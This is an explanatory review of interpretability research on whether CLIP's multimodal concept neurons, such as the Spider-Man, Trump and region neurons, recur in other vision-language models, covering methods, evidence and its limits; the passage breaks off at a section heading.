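# Recurrence of CLIP's concept neurons in independently trained vision-language models

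## CLIP, its multimodal neurons, and what would count as recurrence

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Each has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures from the web and their captions, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar numbers. A user can then sort pictures into categories they choose by writing a sentence for each, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and checking which sentence's numbers are closer to the picture's.

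*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that single units inside CLIP's image encoders respond to one person, place, emotion or brand, whether the image is a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Laboratories have since trained many other models on images and text. If the same units recur in those models, the likely cause is something general, such as the task of matching pictures to words or the content of the web. If they do not, they may be accidents of a few training runs at one company, and what researchers learned about them would not apply to later models. Whether the units recur depends a good deal on what counts as "the same unit" and "another model".

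### How CLIP learns

Alec Radford and colleagues described the training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and started both encoders from random weights. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. The image encoder gives a vector $x_i$ for each picture and the text encoder a vector $y_j$ for each caption, all scaled to length one, and the dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ measures how similar picture $i$ is to caption $j$. A batch allows $N^2$ pairings, a little over a billion, and only $N$ of them are true. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

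$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term compares a picture's own caption with every caption in the batch, and the right-hand term compares a caption's own picture with every picture in the batch. Each logarithm is near zero when the true pair scores far higher than the false ones, and falls as the false pairs' scores get closer to the true pair's. Training therefore raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of false pairs, which is why it is called "contrastive". The temperature $\tau$, which is also learned, sets how much small differences in similarity count.

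The loss depends only on dot products, and rotating all the picture and caption vectors together leaves these unchanged. An image encoder has to represent Spider-Man somehow to match pictures of him with captions about him, but the loss is the same whether that information is in one unit or spread over hundreds. Whatever favours single units must come from elsewhere in the network, most plausibly from the nonlinear functions between layers, which act on each unit separately. So two models that do equally well on the same objective need not have the same neurons.

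### Two kinds of neuron

OpenAI trained five CLIP models that use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, as the image encoder, and three that use a vision transformer. "Neuron" means something different in each of these two architectures.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter slides over the previous layer's output and computes a number at every position, and these numbers form a map of the picture. Some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for one position in that map and call the whole map a channel, as Feucht and Bau (2024) point out in *Neuron Interpretation*. Goh and colleagues, like most later studies, treat the whole channel as the neuron. They studied the final convolutional layer, mostly in a mid-sized model called RN50x4, where that layer has 2,560 channels, each a 9×9 map. The mean or maximum of a map gives one number for the whole picture.

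A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, 49 of them in the version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, and keeps a vector for each patch, plus an extra one (the class token) from which the final output comes. Attention layers move information between these vectors. Between the attention layers sit small feed-forward networks, or MLPs, which process each vector separately. If $h$ is the vector for one patch, the MLP computes

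$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, and then shrinks $m$ back to the length of $h$. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define a neuron as one entry of $m$. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, use the same definition. In ViT-B/32 the vector $h$ has 768 entries and $m$ has 3,072, which over twelve layers makes 36,864 neurons.

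A practical reason for looking at $m$ is that its entries may be easier to interpret. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) synthesised images that excite single entries at various places in a transformer of this width. The images for MLP neurons were much easier to interpret than those for the 768-entry vectors inside the attention layers. They hypothesise that the narrower vectors mix concepts that the wider MLP layer has room to keep apart.

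A neuron's position in the network also matters. In a ResNet CLIP, only one pooling step separates the final convolutional layer from the output vector. In a transformer CLIP, an MLP neuron's direct effect on the output is negligible, according to Gandelsman and colleagues. It influences the output through later attention layers, and the neurons with the largest indirect effects are fairly late in the network but not at the very end. Someone who fails to find a ResNet neuron's counterpart in a transformer may therefore have searched the wrong layer.

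### The Spider-Man neuron

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the best-known multimodal neuron, unit 244 in the layer of RN50x4 described above, while looking through the images that most activated each unit. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of the character, spider-shaped icons, and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier trained without captions. That unit responds to photographs of people's faces, but barely to drawn faces or writing.

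They took the name "multimodal" and the comparison from neuroscience. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported a cell in an epilepsy patient's hippocampus that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. Feucht finds the analogy a little odd, because CLIP cannot succeed at its training task without mapping images to high-level meanings, though she grants that it is surprising to find some of those meanings in single neurons. If the task largely explains why CLIP represents these concepts, other models trained on the same task should represent them too, and only their concentration in single neurons remains to be explained.

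"Responds to text" has a narrow meaning in this literature. The image encoder never receives a caption. It receives pixels, and some of those pixels may form letters: a shop sign, a book cover, or a word that a researcher has rendered as a picture for the purpose. The Spider-Man neuron responds to a picture of the word "spider" in the way it responds to a picture of a spider. Other authors use "multimodal neuron" differently. *Better Together*, for instance, applies it to units whose activations for video clips (*Better Together*, 2025)

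 correlate with their activations for the words spoken in them. A network of that sort takes text as a separate input, which CLIP's image encoder does not.

### Three forms of recurrence

Suppose model A has a neuron for some concept. In the weakest sense, model B has the concept too if it is *decodable* from B's activations. To test this, a researcher records B's activations for pictures with and without the concept and trains a linear probe (a weighted sum of the units with a threshold) on them. If the probe separates new pictures with the concept from those without it, B represents the concept somewhere, perhaps spread over many neurons.

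A *dedicated unit* is a more demanding criterion, requiring a single neuron or feature in B that responds mainly to the concept. One test is to restrict the probe to one neuron at a time, a technique that Feucht and Bau describe from work on language models. What counts as "mainly" is a matter of judgement. CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their concept, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues cautioned that they did not mean single cells coding uniquely for one thing. Two studies with the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether a model has a Spider-Man neuron because they use different thresholds.

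The strongest form of recurrence is the *matched unit*. Researchers don't have to name a concept in advance to find one. They show both models the same large and varied set of pictures and look for a neuron in each whose responses rise and fall together, usually by computing a correlation.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Model A has a neuron for Venice, while model B has one for canals and another for Italy. The test set contains equal numbers of four kinds of picture.

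| Picture | A: Venice neuron | B: canal neuron | B: Italy neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The summed activation of B's canal and Italy neurons exceeds 1.5 only for Venice, so a probe can identify Venice without error. But B has no dedicated Venice neuron, since half the pictures that activate the canal neuron show Amsterdam and half of those that activate the Italy neuron show Rome. A's Venice neuron also has no good match in B. Its correlation with each of B's two neurons is about 0.58, and if A also has a canal neuron, B's canal neuron will pair with that one instead.

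According to OpenAI's summary of the 2021 research, CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and they could not break the concept down neatly into units such as "California" and "city".

Both models can also have a dedicated unit for the same concept without the two units matching. If B had a Venice neuron that responded to photographs but ignored the written name, it would track A's neuron closely on photographs of the city but differ from it on pictures of words. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of test pictures, and a set of ordinary photographs provides little evidence about the multimodal part of the claim. Two units can also match closely because both respond to a texture, or to the same odd mixture of things, so a match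 is evidence about concept neurons only when someone has also worked out what the pair responds to.

### Why a concept may have no neuron of its own

Goh and colleagues say that, like San Francisco, the vast majority of people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is called *polysemantic* (a neuron with one coherent meaning is *monosemantic*). In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 18% polysemantic and 76% interpretable. Gandelsman and colleagues found polysemantic behaviour far more widely in transformer versions of CLIP, where ships and cars shared a neuron, for example. They inferred a neuron's meanings from its effect on the output, whereas Goh and colleagues examined the images and words that activated it most, which can miss weaker second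 meanings. The two studies also used different models and layers, so their results do not cleanly compare ResNets with transformers.

The standard explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one experiment, they made a network represent five features in two dimensions and varied how rarely each feature occurred. Sharing dimensions helped the network when features were rare.

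Two neurons can represent three colours as arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, an example that also appears in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). The dot product with a colour's arrow gives the reading for that colour. A purely red picture gives 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. A picture with both red and green gives ½ for each instead of 1. Errors arise when features occur together, so the scheme works well if most features are absent most of the time.

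Turning all three arrows by the same angle leaves every colour as easy to decode as before, but each of the two neurons, which are the axes of the plane, now responds to a different blend. Two networks could therefore hold identical features and share no neurons. Dravid and colleagues build on the same idea, reasoning that a neuron that mostly carries one feature should be reproducible in another network, while neurons that mix many features can mix them differently each time. A feature's frequency probably matters as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. On that reasoning, Spider-Man, who appears often online, is more likely to have a neuron in another model than a minor politician is.

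Researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that they train on a model's activations. It takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a much longer list of feature values, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. From $f$ it then rebuilds $h$ as $\hat h = W_d f + b_d$. In the simplest version training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$$

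The squared term penalizes errors in the copy, and the other term, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, keeps most feature values at zero. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space, which need not line up with a neuron. In the colour example, a successful autoencoder would recover three features from two neurons.

The features seem cleaner than the neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a test on CLIP, a standard vision transformer and DINOv2 (an image model trained without captions). Raters scored 640 visualisations per layer without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a feature, and the features scored consistently higher. A sparse autoencoder can therefore supply a dedicated unit for a concept where the model has no dedicated neuron, though that unit depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained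 and how many features the researcher allowed.

### How separate the models are

Finding the same neuron in two models is more informative when the models have less in common. OpenAI's CLIP models differ in size, architecture and random starting weights, but the same laboratory trained them with the same loss and dataset. A neuron that appears in all of them is not a fluke of one training run, but it may still be a product of the data, and examining more models trained on the same data cannot rule that out. For example, Goh and colleagues found a Donald Trump neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They note that OpenAI collected the dataset in 2019, and they think a dataset collected in 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

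OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, provides models trained with the same recipe on public collections such as LAION-2B. A neuron that recurs in these models does not depend on the particular pictures in OpenAI's private dataset. These models are not fully independent of the original, though, because LAION, the non-profit group that assembled the collection, used OpenAI's CLIP to discard web pairs whose picture and caption scored as too dissimilar. Pairs that the original model handled well were thus more likely to be kept, and the new models may have learned some of its concepts from them.

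More distant still is a model from another laboratory with its own data and its own objective. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), drops the comparison across the batch and treats each pairing of a picture and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question. Its loss for one pairing is

$$\log\left(1+e^{z_{ij}(-t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right)$$

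where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. A concept neuron in such a model cannot owe its existence to CLIP's exact loss, although it may still owe it to captions. To test the role of captions one needs a visual-only model such as DINOv2.

These differences do not always occur together. Goh and colleagues also looked at an early version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained to predict caption text word by word, and its features seemed similar. Because that version had a different training objective but came from the same laboratory, the comparison provides some evidence about the effect of the objective but little about the effect of the data.

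Some apparent recurrences are only copies. Many models that generate text about pictures contain CLIP's image encoder, and if the builders left its weights unchanged, a Spider-Man neuron inside such a model is the original one. If they trained the encoder further, the neuron still did not develop independently, because training began from CLIP's weights. A model trained to imitate CLIP's outputs is not fully independent either. Even models without these links to CLIP can share training data, since two laboratories that crawl the web separately will both collect many pictures of Spider-Man, often the same ones. Changing the architecture or loss does not remove that overlap.

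## What inspection by hand found in the first CLIP models

The earliest evidence on recurrence comes from within the CLIP family. Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4 but also examined the final convolutional layer of other sizes, four models in all, and report multimodal neurons in every size. All four models had ResNet image encoders, and the article does not cover the vision-transformer versions of CLIP.

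Most of the article is about single neurons in one model. Only a few sentences discuss whether a neuron has a counterpart in a model of another size, and the comparisons behind them vary considerably between kinds of concept.

### How the researchers read a neuron

In the simplest method, the researchers ran a large collection of pictures through the model and looked at the ones that activated a given neuron most. They did the same with pictures of individual English words. One neuron that responds to the colour yellow, for instance, also responds to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

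Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead of finding one. A program works out how the neuron's activation $a$ would change with each pixel of a picture $x$, and moves all the pixels a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

After many steps the picture contains something that strongly excites the neuron. This works badly for a neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word, because the program tends to draw all three on top of each other or to settle on one. The team therefore invented a version that steers the picture towards a theme. They trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to separate pictures of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary pictures, and then maximised

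$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the earlier layer, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from that list, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term is large when the earlier units that drive the neuron are also the ones that indicate a face. A face therefore appears in the finished picture partly because the method favours faces. The method can show which faces a neuron responds to, but it is poor evidence that the neuron prefers faces to other things. The team also struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why, so they could not inspect every size equally well.

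Both tools concentrate on the pictures that activate a neuron most, but for a few neurons the researchers examined the whole range of activations. They divided the range into equal intervals, from most negative to most positive, and drew a fixed number of pictures from each. Filling the outermost intervals required running millions of pictures through the model. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without seeing the activations. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500 pictures this way. They used the labels to estimate how likely each category is at a given level of activation. The researchers note that this measures precision (for example, how many of the pictures at a given level show Trump) and not recall (how many of all Trump pictures reach that level).

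The figure of 76% interpretable neurons comes from a quicker check of only 50 neurons, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 88%. The researchers could not interpret 6% of the neurons, and the rest were polysemantic. The interval accounts for the random choice of neurons, but not for the possibility that other people might have judged the same neurons more strictly.

### Person neurons

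RN50x4 has a neuron for Jesus that responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Another responds to Hitler and, more weakly, to German food. The team examined the Donald Trump neuron most closely. They collected about 650 pictures across its range of activations and measured activation in standard deviations from zero, since the raw scale is arbitrary. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures were related to Trump.

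That is an extreme level of activation, and the figure doesn't show how the neuron responds to an ordinary photograph of Trump. A second test partly answered this. The researchers searched the web for photographs of eleven well-known people giving a speech at a microphone, discarded those without a clear view of the face, and compared the neuron's median response to each person. The median was highest for Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, also activated the neuron, but less strongly. Activation fell below zero for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and for pictures the team found by searching for "black rights" and "gay rights". The researchers came to think of such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

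Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Chris Olah, a co-author, said in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that some of the models had an Obama neuron and some had a Clinton neuron, but Trump always had one. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he also said that the Obama neuron was in "some of these models". The Clinton neuron is harder to reconcile with the article, because Goh and colleagues knew only of neurons that responded weakly to Hillary Clinton. Olah may have meant Bill Clinton or misremembered after three years. Nobody published a table showing which models had neurons for which people, which would settle the question.

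How surprising is it that one person turned up every time? Suppose that 20 celebrities each had an even chance of getting a neuron in each of four models, independently of one another. The probability that at least one of them would appear in all four is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2^4}\right)^{20}\approx 0.72$$

If the researchers noticed Trump only because of his perfect record, luck could easily explain it. Luck is less plausible, though, because anyone asked in advance to guess which face would dominate English-language captions in 2019 would probably have named him.

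The authors think chance plays a large part in which people get a neuron, but that the odds rise with how often a person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them. They suggest that strong reactions matter because they affect what people write under a picture, sometimes regardless of what else it shows. They don't report measuring either factor, so this is a reasonable guess based on one clear case and a few intermittent ones.

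### Region neurons

The neurons for parts of the world give more to compare. In RN50x4 they respond to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing, wildlife, public figures and faces. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabeled world map. A neuron might respond weakly to some patch of a map by accident, so the authors advise checking that it picks out the same region on several maps and also responds to place names from that region. The regions range in size from the northern hemisphere, whose neuron responds to bears, moose and coniferous forest, to the US West Coast.

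Every model the team examined has an Australia neuron, but some seem to lack one for the United Kingdom. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because English-language captions must include many British subjects, and the authors doubt that prevalence fully explains which regions get a neuron. They suggest that outcomes vary more where a concept fits naturally into a broader category. In models without a UK neuron, British content seems to fall under a Europe neuron. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no obvious larger unit to join and is perhaps harder to split. Models also differ in whether they divide a region. Some have a single Africa neuron, while others have several, for example one for the south and west and another for the east, and RN50x4 has three.

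The idea fits the hierarchy the team saw within a model. A Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, so it can partly substitute for a missing UK neuron. The general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to pictures that clearly belong to the West Coast, which activate the more specific neuron instead. If the idea is right, a model without a UK neuron represents British content through other neurons, and a linear probe should still be able to tell British pictures from French ones. But the team calls the idea an intuition and arrived at it after seeing the cases it explains. A proper test would list regions with and without a natural parent category beforehand and then count how often each gets its own neuron, but the team reports no such count.

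They also describe the choice of regions as "stochastic", that is, partly random. The models they compared differed in their random starting weights, but they differed in size as well. A UK neuron might be missing from one model because training happened to go that way, or because a smaller network had less room for it. Separating the two would take several models of the same size trained from different starting points, which the article does not include. (Dravid and colleagues later took up the role of size with OpenCLIP models.)

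One comparison of region neurons is based on a count. The team listed the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, along with their adjectives, the words for their inhabitants, and currencies. They then identified the five words that most activated each neuron when rendered as images. In RN50x4, all five were on the list for 64 of the 2,560 neurons, or 2.5%. In other CLIP models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

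This count has the advantage of applying the same rule to every model, without anyone judging neurons by eye. The rule is strict, so it excludes a Canada neuron whose top words include "hockey" and a German one that responds to "volkswagen". To allow for such cases in RN50x4, the authors estimated how many neurons were regional among those with four, three or fewer listed words, and arrived at about 4%, or as much as 8% on a generous definition. The rule cannot show whether the neurons in two models stand for the same places. Two models could each have 2.5% regional neurons, with one covering European countries and the other American states.

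### Emotion and brand neurons

RN50x4 has dozens of neurons that respond to emotions. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy", and the surprise neuron to "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. The team also applied the labelling procedure to a neuron they associated with mental illness, again with the labeller unaware of the activations. The pictures that activated it most strongly all belonged to categories for negative mental states, while those with the most negative activations showed things like exercise, sports and music events.

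English has many more words for emotions than the model has emotion neurons, so the researchers studied how it represents emotions without a neuron of their own. For sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", they computed how much each image neuron contributes to a match with the sentence, then used sparse regression to find the few neurons that best characterised each emotion. The regression expressed jealousy as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. Before checking the results, the researchers removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words from the lists by hand. They then artificially raised the activation of each emotion's top neuron while the model processed a blank picture, and the score for the emotion word went up.

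With such recipes, a second model could have a neuron for jealousy and none for grumpiness, and still match pictures with captions about either. The article does not report whether any of the other CLIP models is like that. It gives no count of emotion neurons in models of other sizes and no list of emotions that recur.

The article gives brand neurons even less attention. They appear in its gallery of neuron families with one sentence of explanation, which compares them to the neurons for people's identities, and they get no case study or selectivity curve. The gallery draws its examples from all four models and sorts them by theme, so its "brand" family shows that at least one of the four models has such neurons. It doesn't show that each model has them, or that any two models have neurons for the same company.

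A related concept, money, has at least been tested through a model's behaviour. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in RN50x4, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. The researchers wrote dollar signs over about 7% of the area of each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and the model classified 36% of them as piggy banks. Goh and colleagues believe that such attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, which would make the attacks an easy way to look for these neurons in other models. The experiment does not establish this, because a model that stored "money" across two hundred neurons could make the same mistake if writing and objects affected those neurons in the same way. A successful attack on another model would therefore show that it connects the written sign with the object, which is better evidence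 of a decodable concept than of a dedicated neuron. Success rates have been published only for RN50x4.

### The version trained to predict captions

An early version of CLIP learned to predict captions word by word. The only published comparison of its features is a remark that they "seem pretty similar", with no examples or counts and no mention of the size of the model or its training data.

The model probably came from OpenAI's first attempt, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which trained an image network and a text transformer together from scratch to produce a picture's caption. OpenAI gave up this approach because it took three times as long to learn to recognise ImageNet's categories as a simpler system that predicted which words occur in a caption, regardless of their order. Switching the simpler system to the contrastive objective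 then made it four times as efficient.

If the remark is right, concept neurons do not depend on CLIP's practice of comparing each caption with thousands of wrong ones. That agrees with the explanation Goh and colleagues propose for these neurons. They note that language models tend to learn abstract features for topics, so a network that has to connect pictures with text must either lose those features on the text side or build visual counterparts of them on the image side. The argument applies equally well to choosing a caption and to writing one. It also implies that pictures alone would not be enough, although Goh and colleagues leave room for exceptions. They presume that face-recognition systems also contain person neurons, but ones that don't respond to names and associated things, and they say earlier models may contain unnoticed multimodal neurons.

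### One dataset behind all the models

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes a single collection of training pictures, which OpenAI named WebImageText, and every released CLIP model made 32 passes through it. The Trump neuron may therefore result partly from this collection.

OpenAI's method of collecting the data makes that possibility worth taking seriously. The company drew up 500,000 search terms and looked for image-text pairs whose text included one of them, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, so famous people and countries would mostly have had their own terms. The limit reduces the differences between very common and moderately common subjects, which may partly explain why prevalence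 predicts the region neurons so poorly. But a subject could still exceed the limit through other terms. A picture of Trump could also have come in under "president" or "wall", and a picture of London under many other British terms. A laboratory that gathered its pairs differently would give its model a different mixture of subjects, and perhaps a different set of neurons.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that many of the features he and his colleagues had found to recur across vision models, such as curve detectors, are in the early layers, and that CLIP's early layers contain many of them too. In later layers, he said, the training data matters more. Models trained to recognise places develop neurons for the angle from which a building is viewed, which he had not found in models trained on ImageNet, while the ImageNet models have neurons for dogs and cats that the places models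 lack. CLIP's concept neurons are in the last convolutional layer, so the recurrence of curve detectors is little evidence that concept neurons recur. On the Lex Fridman Podcast three years later, Olah still called the broader idea, that artificial and biological networks converge on the same features, a "wild speculation" from a few data points.

### What a label leaves out

People assigned names such as "the Trump neuron". The researchers chose their labels after looking at hundreds of pictures and words for each neuron, which is more care than most such work takes. But the categories for the labelling plots reflected what the team already supposed the neuron to be about, even though the labeller could not see the activations. Gabriel Goh had also built a search tool that made neurons easier to discover. A search is more likely to find a counterpart for a concept someone thought to look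 for, and failing to find a UK neuron among two thousand or more channels is weaker evidence than finding one.

Some labels are also less precise than they appear. The article presents one of RN50x4's three Africa neurons as the East Africa neuron, but the caption of the accompanying plot describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", a country in West Africa. Either the name is misleading, or the plot shows a different neuron and readers have no curve for the one under discussion. The authors say they lacked the cultural knowledge to distinguish the three neurons in detail. The plot also shows that the neuron responds to flags, country names and other national symbols at high activations, but mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture at medium activations, which are far more common, so a name based on its top pictures would miss most of what it does.

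Automatic labelling has a similar problem. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) reports a test on 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's smallest ResNet. An older labelling program, MILAN, had described 168 of them as "text". The newer method, which uses a language model, often found the particular word that activated the neuron, or a subject that the words had in common, such as video games. This independently confirms that neurons in a second size of CLIP respond to specific written words. It also shows that the apparent overlap between two models can depend on the vocabulary of the person or program labelling the neurons, since two neurons labelled "text" may have nothing else in common.

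Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn from a neuron's top pictures. They showed volunteers pictures that strongly or weakly activate a unit, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. The nine models included a ResNet-50 trained in the manner of CLIP. With natural pictures as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic pictures from feature visualisation helped less in every model. These scores are for the easiest version of the task, in which the two new pictures came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, and performance dropped sharply with less extreme pictures. The units came from many layers, so the scores do not apply directly to the final layer, where the concept neurons are. Still, the results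 suggest that people who think they understand a neuron from its top pictures often can't predict how it responds to other pictures.

Four years after the original article, Bocini (2025) independently checked the Trump and Australia neurons in a master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*. OpenAI's online catalogue of neurons was no longer available, so he rebuilt it for RN50x4 and retested ten neurons with pictures he had collected himself. All ten separated their concept from other pictures almost perfectly. Strong results were to be expected because he had chosen highly selective neurons, but they do confirm that the Trump and Australia neurons respond to the concepts the original team reported. He then asked 110 people to name what they saw in pictures, some of them synthetic, that strongly activated each neuron. They gave the expected answer for 87% of the pictures for a fire neuron,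 61% for Trump and 33% for Australia. Part of the gap may come from the question, since a person who sees a kangaroo has no particular reason to write "Australia".

The synthetic pictures that Bocini generated to excite the Trump neuron activated it more than any photograph did, but nobody recognised Trump in any of them. His procedure maximised activation, whereas the usual feature visualisation tools produce more natural pictures at lower activation. The recognisable portraits in galleries of neurons therefore depend partly on the settings of the visualisation program. All of this work concerns RN50x4, the model in which the neurons were first found, so it adds no new case of recurrence.

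The original team also did not measure how closely neurons with the same name agree across models. They could have shown all four models the same thousand pictures and correlated the responses of the four Trump neurons, but they published no such correlation. Their evidence, judged by eye, supports the claim that several models have dedicated units for Trump and for Australia, but it does not establish that the units in different models respond alike to the same pictures.

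## Searches for named concepts in later contrastive models

The Trump and Australia neurons belong to convolutional networks. Researchers have since looked for units with a recognisable meaning in CLIP's vision transformers and, much less often, in models from other laboratories. Some start with a concept and search for a unit that responds to it, while others name each unit in turn. Success with either method shows that one model has a dedicated unit for the concept. Most of these studies use transformers that OpenAI trained on the same private dataset as the convolutional models, so they are better evidence about the effect of architecture than of data.

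### Death and music in a vision transformer

The closest early parallel to the 2021 neurons comes from Ghiasi and colleagues, who found two units in layer 10 of a twelve-layer CLIP transformer. The image they synthesised to activate the first, which they call a "death neuron", resembles skulls beside tombstones, and the ImageNet photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For the second, the synthetic image shows a disco ball, and the top photographs show boomboxes, a record player and a performer. The objects in each group look so different that a shared colour or texture probably doesn't explain why they activate the same unit.

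Ghiasi and colleagues also describe neurons in layer 5 that seem to respond to how a picture is arranged. One responds most to pictures with sharp internal boundaries, such as before-and-after pairs, another to views from above, and a third to many copies of the same object. They suggest that CLIP needs such neurons because captions contain adjectives and prepositions as well as nouns, and they report that transformers trained only to classify images lack them.

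All of these findings rest on visual inspection. The researchers do not report how many neurons they examined before choosing these examples, or how thoroughly they searched the classifiers for counterparts. For the two concept neurons, they print seven of the ten top photographs. "Halloween" or "horror films" would fit the first neuron about as well as "death" does, and testing it on a few photographs of funerals and pumpkins could help decide between these labels. The researchers also did not show the model pictures of the words "death" and "music". The neurons respond to varied photographs of a theme, which is only part of what made the 2021 neurons multimodal.

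### How many concepts one neuron serves

Because a neuron in a CLIP transformer acts mainly through later attention layers, Gandelsman and colleagues calculated the change in the output vector that it causes by this route for each image. Call this change $\phi_n(I)$ for neuron $n$ and image $I$. They found that it is close to

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\,r_n + b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction, $b_n$ is a constant, and only the number $x_n(I)$ depends on the image. CLIP's captions have vectors in the same space, so the researchers could describe the neuron by writing $r_n$ as a weighted sum of the vectors of a few words or phrases. They took these from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written.

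Some results are hard to name, such as neuron 2914 in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Gandelsman and colleagues count it as polysemantic, but someone looking for concept neurons could reasonably call it a luxury neuron. Its top words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and "cirrus" fits if it means the maker of light aircraft and not the cloud. Its top descriptions mention a stretch limousine, a pinstripe suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand, but the fourth is about the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

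Their method somewhat favours that conclusion, because it needed about 128 texts per neuron to recover nearly all of the model's ImageNet accuracy, and a sum of 128 texts will usually mention several things. But the photographs independently support the conclusion, since the images on which one neuron has its largest effects include both cars and boats.

The same neurons are still selective. Gandelsman and colleagues kept each neuron's effect on the images where it was large and replaced it with its average on the rest, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. Each neuron matters for less than 2% of images. In ImageNet, 2% is as many images as 20 of the 1,000 categories contain, so one neuron could respond to several concepts.

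They repeated these measurements on ViT-L/14, a larger transformer trained on LAION's public data. The effects were again selective and close to a single direction, but spread over more layers. This is a rare check on a model with different training data, but it shows only that a general property of neurons recurs, not that the two models have neurons for the same concepts.

Sparse autoencoders may separate concepts that single neurons mix. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares the top images for autoencoder features with those for ordinary units in a CLIP transformer, which it describes as polysemantic. The features include one for blond hair and one for pictures containing writing. The second shows that a feature can respond to text as a kind of visual content, which is different from linking a particular written name to the thing it names.

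### Labels from a program

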